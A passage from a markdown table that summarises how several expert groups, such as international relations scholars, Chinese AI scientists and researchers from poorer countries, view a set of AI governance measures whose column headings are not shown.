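| **International relations scholars** | In favour | In favour, through several bodies | In favour | Useful but hard to achieve | Doubtful while the great powers are rivals |
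| **Chinese AI scientists** | In favour | In favour | In favour, among signatories of the joint statements | In favour, among the same signatories | Red lines, among the same signatories |
| **Researchers on present harms** | In favour, if independent of companies | In favour, if they cover existing harms | In favour | Divided | Divided |
| **Researchers from poorer countries** | In favour, with a larger role | In favour, if they cover local languages | In favour, with regional warning systems | Worried about who would be in charge | Worried about losing access |
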